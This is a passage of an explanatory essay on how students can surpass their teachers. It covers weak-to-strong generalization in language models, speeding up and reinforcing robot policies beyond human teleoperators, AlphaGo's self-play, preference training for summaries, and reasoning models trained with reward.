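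Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They measured how far the large model's score rose from the small model's score towards the score it would reach with correct labels. If those two scores are 60% and 90%, a score of 75% recovers half of the gap.

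The large models outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. The largest often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language-understanding datasets. Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the weakest supervisors gave almost no gain. The large models recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer.

This doesn't conflict with the theory of matching. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the large model would imitate its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, and the gain would be zero. But they trained on limited data for a short time. When the two models differed greatly in size, accuracy often rose and then fell during training, much as in distillation overshoot. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language datasets, but finding that moment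 requires correct labels. When the models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising until training ended.

It does show that the extra information needn't come from a reward or a designer. The large model had already learned much from its original training text, and the weak labels mainly indicated which task to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after learning from a teacher with 70%. It explores complementary knowledge as an explanation, meaning that each model is right about some things the other gets wrong.

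Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Adding a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagreed with the labels, reduced the copying further. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the term raised the recovered share of the gap on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

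However, the experiment compares the large model with the small model, not with people. The large model's training text contained plenty of human work on similar tasks, so the experiment shows that weak labels can bring out abilities the model already has. It gives less reason to expect the same for abilities no human has shown.

#### Borrowing only the improvement

Copying everything from a smaller teacher can hold a student back. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, therefore transfer only the difference between a better and a worse small model. They subtract the worse model's token scores from the better one's, add the result to the scores of the larger student's original version, and use the sum as the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise transfers the change that reinforcement learning made in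 a weak teacher.

In Yu and colleagues' main test, the teacher was the better small model, which had trained on maths by reinforcement learning and scored 48.8%. The student was twice its size but started at 17.0%, so the teacher was weaker only in being smaller. Ordinary distillation raised the student to 46.5%, just below the teacher, and the new method raised it to 51.8%. On programming, the new method also beat ordinary distillation, but its 60.9% was slightly below the teacher's 61.5%.

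Yu and colleagues also tried two small models that had not trained with a program that checked their answers. These scored 14.9% and 1.7% on maths, both worse than the student, yet using the difference between them raised the student's score from 17.0% to 23.0%. This gain came from extrapolation alone, which assumes that whatever makes a medium-sized model better than a tiny one would also improve a larger one. The student improved much more, to 51.8%, when one of the small models had trained with the answer-checking program.

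## Robots and large systems that passed their human teachers

A robot arm usually learns from teleoperation, in which a person controls it remotely while software records the movements. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, note that delays in what the operator sees and controls favour slow, cautious motions. A policy cloned from such recordings is slow too, so a robot can outperform the demonstrator by learning to move faster. But beating a teleoperator is easier than beating a person working by hand, who can probably fold a shirt much faster than they could through a robot.

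### Playing the recordings faster

Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, speed up a cloned policy without any practice or learned reward. The policy plans a series of positions for the robot's hand, which the demonstrations spaced 0.05 seconds apart, and SAIL shortens the gaps. If it did nothing else, the arm would lag behind its targets and reach situations missing from the recordings, where the next plan would be worse. SAIL therefore makes four other changes:

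- The policy learns the positions that the arm actually reached in the demonstrations, rather than those the operator commanded, and a stiffer controller tracks them.
- Each plan continues smoothly from the one before, unless the arm has strayed so far that the old plan is a poor guide.
- The robot slows down for delicate moments, which the software recognises by intricate movement or by the gripper opening or closing.
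- The robot keeps following the old plan while the network computes the next.

The last change also limits the robot's speed. If a new plan takes 0.2 seconds to compute and the old one has 20 steps left, each step must last at least 0.01 seconds, so the robot can move at most five times as fast as in the demonstrations.

On five simulated tasks, SAIL ran 1.2 to 4 times as fast as the demonstrations. Its success rate stayed within five percentage points of the rate for the same kind of policy at normal speed. However, the researchers had removed the simulated arm's torque limits, and a program had generated the demonstrations for two of the tasks.

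The real robots had no such help. The table compares SAIL with a policy that was simply sped up. Each made ten attempts per task, with a target of five times the original speed.

| Task | SAIL's speed relative to demonstrations | SAIL's success rate | Success rate of the simply sped-up policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1.8 | 40% | 10% |
| Wiping a board | 3.3 | 70% | 90% |
| Putting a bowl in an oven | 2.5 | 100% | 90% |
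| Folding a shirt | 2.2 | 30% | 10% |
| Plating fruit | 2.7 | 80% | 60% |
| Packing chicken | 2.3 | 90% | 40% |
| Serving with two arms | 2.4 | 70% | 40% |

The speeds count only successful attempts. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the demonstrator never fails, SAIL folds shirts at about two thirds of the demonstrator's rate (0.3 × 2.2). Its rate is also lower on cups but higher on the other five tasks. The real-robot tests didn't include the policy at its original speed, so they don't show how many failures the speedup caused.

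Speed also changes the physics of a task. In simulation, the robot sometimes threw a can out of its workspace. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suspect that SAIL did worse at wiping because its stiff controller couldn't adapt to constant contact with the board at high speed.

The designers add to the demonstrations their judgement that faster is better, which is a sign assumption about one feature. This is reasonable here, since the operators were probably slow because of the equipment. It would be wrong for a nurse's robot that moved slowly to avoid frightening a patient. SAIL's rule for delicate moments might not help, because it detects complicated movements and gripper changes, not reasons to be gentle.

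### Letting the robot practise

Lei and colleagues' robots learned from their own attempts. They first cloned teleoperated demonstrations of eight tasks, including pouring, folding a towel and unscrewing a nut. They then alternated between recording their attempts and retraining on the growing collection, and finished with a short period of ordinary reinforcement learning. Average success rose from 67.8% after cloning to 91.8% after retraining and 100% at the end. People supplied 12.5 hours of demonstrations in total, and the robots about 85 hours of practice. (Most tasks had 50 final tests for each version of the policy. Fifty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.)

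In the same amount of time, the robot pushed a T-shaped block into position 20 times, the expert who had recorded the demonstrations 17 times, and a novice 13 times. This is unusually direct evidence of a robot beating its own teacher, though a lead of three in one session is small. The robot also knocked down the pins in all 25 attempts at tabletop bowling, compared with 14 for human players, but those players weren't described as its demonstrators.

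The extra information was a reward. For most tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded, and the designers added small penalties for taking time and for jerky movement. For the block, they wrote a formula that penalised distance from the target position, leaving the block still, and sudden changes of action. The designers therefore specified each feature's weight as well as its sign, which is more than Syed and Schapire required.

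Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, had a robot practise the hardest few seconds of a task, such as pushing an Ethernet plug into its socket. They started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After fine-tuning it on demonstrations, they froze it and trained a much smaller network to adjust its proposed actions. A person labelled each attempt as a success or failure.

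The reward has no term for speed, but discounting makes an earlier success worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, success is worth 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.61 after 50. In the Ethernet task, half of the practised policy's runs were faster than every teleoperated demonstration. The robot also learned to press and wiggle the plug when it didn't go in at once, which no demonstrator had done.

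Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on the human corrections collected during practice, without reinforcement learning. On the Ethernet task, this succeeded about as often as reinforcement learning did but gained much less speed, because the model was still imitating people. Removing the term that kept the small network close to the original model's proposals reduced performance more than any other change they tried. The policy therefore needed human examples to find roughly the right behaviour and reward to improve on it. The test covers only the insertion, starting from a prepared position, so it doesn't show that the robot would beat an operator at the whole job.

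#### Asking for a better action than usual

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used practice to train robots on longer jobs, such as making espresso and folding laundry. They trained a second network to predict how many steps remained until success. If it predicts 300 steps before a movement and 200 after, and the movement takes 50, the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. The movement is labeled "positive" if that lead exceeds a threshold. The policy trains on both good and bad movements with their labels, and after training the researchers ask it for positive ones.

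A stronger version exaggerates the difference between positive and ordinary movements, but Amin and colleagues didn't use it by default. Yang and colleagues' distillation exaggerates a teacher's improvement in a similar way.

On espresso and the harder laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On simple laundry, the robot improved its hourly output by 50% using only its own attempts and success labels, with no human corrections. But all these figures compare the policy with an earlier version of itself, so they don't show that it outperformed the teleoperators.

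Most such practice improves one task at a time. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let policies practise many tasks and then tested them on others. Training a policy to copy its own successes helped much less with new tasks than learning to estimate the value of each action, probably because copying treats every action in a successful attempt as good, while a value estimate can identify the wasted ones. Here too, they compared the policies with their versions before practice, not with a person.

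### Go with and without human games

In the board game Go, a program had already passed its human teachers through practice. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The program first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself, with a win or loss as the reward. It also searched through possible continuations before each move. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

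Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it taught itself:

1. In each position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search explores continuations from the promising moves. The moves it explores most are usually much stronger than the network's own first choices.
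3. The program plays these stronger moves against itself until one side wins.
4. The network trains to predict the search's choices and the winner, which makes the next search stronger.

The third and fourth steps resemble distillation, except that the teacher improves along with the student. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

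Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games played by many human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Search accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that beat the European champion. AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but with human games and hand-made features, was rated 4,858. The human data may have made Master weaker, but the features could also explain the gap.

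In Go, the learner has a perfect simulator and an undisputed reward, both of which robots rarely have. If winning is the only feature, Syed and Schapire's game reduces to maximising the chance of winning. Demonstrations could speed up learning, but the learner wouldn't need them to tell which policies are better.

### Language models

A summary has no final score, so Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained a language model to score well on it.

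People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The model surpassed its demonstrators because of the comparisons, rather than its size. However, the demonstrators were ordinary Reddit users summarizing their own posts, and quality was measured by the preferences of paid judges. Those preferences were partly for length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries, but after the researchers corrected for this, the judges still preferred a larger version's summaries about 65% of the time.

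The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 train first on a huge collection of mostly human text and then on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested a simple form of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model trained on text and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a required format, without first showing it worked solutions to copy. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers raised it to 86.7%.

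That test shows that a model can learn to reason better without demonstrations made to teach it good reasoning. The model may still have needed human examples, because its original training text contained a great deal of mathematics. Reward may also work partly by making the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, as Wang and colleagues found with distillation.

By December 2026, models of this kind had solved mathematical problems that no person had. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. With n variables, trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT has a running time whose exponent grows at least in proportion to n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) disproved the hypothesis with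 an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of the algorithm without human input.

On this problem, the model did better than everyone whose work it had learned from. It could not have copied a solution, because none was known. It may still have combined methods that different people had invented, and we cannot tell from a new proof how much it relied on them.

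### Which ingredient made the difference?

Large systems combine pooled human data with comparisons, rewards or search, and few published tests separate their contributions. The best tests keep most of the system fixed. Xu and colleagues compared practice with imitation of the same human corrections, and Silver and colleagues trained the same network design on human games and on self-play. Both found that imitation alone performed worse. But their results don't show how much reward, search and practice each contributed, because the better system in each test used at least two of them.

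It would be even harder to determine what training on human text contributes to a reasoning model's abilities, because a model trained without such text couldn't read the problems.

None of these systems tests Syed and Schapire's sign-restricted game. Their rewards came from success labels, people's preferences, the rules of Go or answer-checking programs. SAIL assumed the sign of one feature but did not include an adversary. A test could use the Ethernet recordings. The designer would list features such as insertion time, contact force and failed attempts, specify only that less of each is better, and train the robot to beat the average demonstration on all of them at once. Comparing that robot with one trained on success labels would show how well a robot can learn from the signs alone.
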